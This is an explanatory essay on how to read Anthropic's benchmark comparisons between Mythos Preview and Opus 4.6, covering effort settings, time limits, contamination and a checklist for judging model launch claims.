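Suppose Anthropic had run Opus 4.6 at low effort and Mythos Preview at max. These five rows have no low-effort scores for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did compare its effort levels on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test of general computer tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at low effort, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at max. Going from low to max removed about 23% of its failures (10.3 of 44.9 points).

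If higher effort would remove the same share of failures on the other tests, only part of each reported gain would be due to the new model:

| Test | Reported gain | Gain left after the correction | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.2 | 1.2 | No clear improvement |
| HLE, without tools | 16.8 | 3.0 | Larger than chance, but a small leak or the change of grader could explain it |
| HLE, with tools | 11.6 | 0.8 | No clear improvement |
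| USAMO 2026 | 55.3 | 42.1 | Still a large improvement |
| FigQA, without tools | 21.2 | 11.7 | Probably an improvement |

The corrected gains are rough, because effort may affect exam scores quite differently from scores on computer tasks. They do show that unequal settings can distort even a difference of 12 standard errors. A standard error measures only chance variation, and running the older model at low effort would lower its score every time.

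Comparing both models at max effort can also put the older one at a disadvantage. On MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort but 59.5% at max. Anthropic put the lower score in its table "to avoid cherry-picking". On BrowseComp, the web-search test, Opus 4.6 did better with thinking switched off.

A longer time limit can have a similar effect. Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under the standard limits, 16.6 points more than Opus 4.6. It scored 92.1% when Anthropic ran a corrected version of the test with a four-hour limit. If Anthropic had put that score in the summary table without rerunning Opus 4.6, the gain would have appeared to be 26.7 points. Anthropic kept 82% in the table and reported the other result separately.

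The conclusion about the USAMO gain depends most on the exam's date. If the exam had taken place before the training cutoff and its solutions had been online, the model could have gained all 55 points by memorising a few proofs.

### The claim in three versions

| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Too strong | Mythos Preview understands science far better than Opus 4.6 and is a much better scientist. |
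| Too weak | Answer keys contain errors and questions leak, so these scores are no evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6. |
| Supported | In Anthropic's own tests at max effort, Mythos Preview answered many more expert-level academic questions correctly than Opus 4.6, wrote much better proofs on a new mathematics exam, and read figures from biology papers more accurately. |

The strong version fails because none of the five rows tests research or requires the model to explain a phenomenon and predict what would happen if something changed. The system card also contains some evidence against it. Anthropic's staff reported that when Mythos Preview investigated faults in live computer systems, it often confused correlation with causation and did not adjust well to other hypotheses. It also tended to settle on a single root cause when several factors might have contributed. These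 would be serious weaknesses in a scientist, although diagnosing servers is different from laboratory work.

In the weak version, any flaw could explain any gain. Errors in HLE's answer key are no reason to doubt the USAMO result, and memorisation would have to be implausibly widespread to explain all the gains on HLE and FigQA. The supported version leaves out GPQA Diamond because a gain of about six questions adds little to the other evidence.

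Anthropic's phrase about a leap "in scores" is accurate because it describes the results, not what they mean. A reader who shortens it to "a leap in science" makes a stronger claim without further evidence.

### A checklist for the next launch

- Did both models take the same version of the test, and how many of its answers are wrong?
- Did both have the same effort, tools, limits and grader, or did each have its best known setup?
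- Did the company rerun the predecessor or copy its old score?
- Did safeguards block any questions, and which model answered them?
- Is the gain at least twice its standard error?
- How many answers would the successor have had to memorise to produce the gain?
- Which subjects or skills improved?
- What did the extra points cost?
- Is there evidence from work like the reader's own?
- Does the claim go beyond what the test asked the models to do?

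Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 meets several of these criteria. Vonk reports that the launch table includes the predecessor, Fable 5.1, and that the system card explains how Anthropic made its measurements. Anthropic also published scores and costs at different effort levels for the coding test FrontierCode. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that the model scored 49.1% at xhigh effort for $14.19 a task and 45.7% at max effort for $44.70 a task.

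The system card includes a biology exercise with teams of experts, which provides evidence from real work. According to the card, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model was highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis but showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was.

In the table's cybersecurity and biology rows, the scores in the Fable column are from Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. A biologist with an ordinary subscription should therefore not expect Fable 5.2 to match the biology scores listed under its name.
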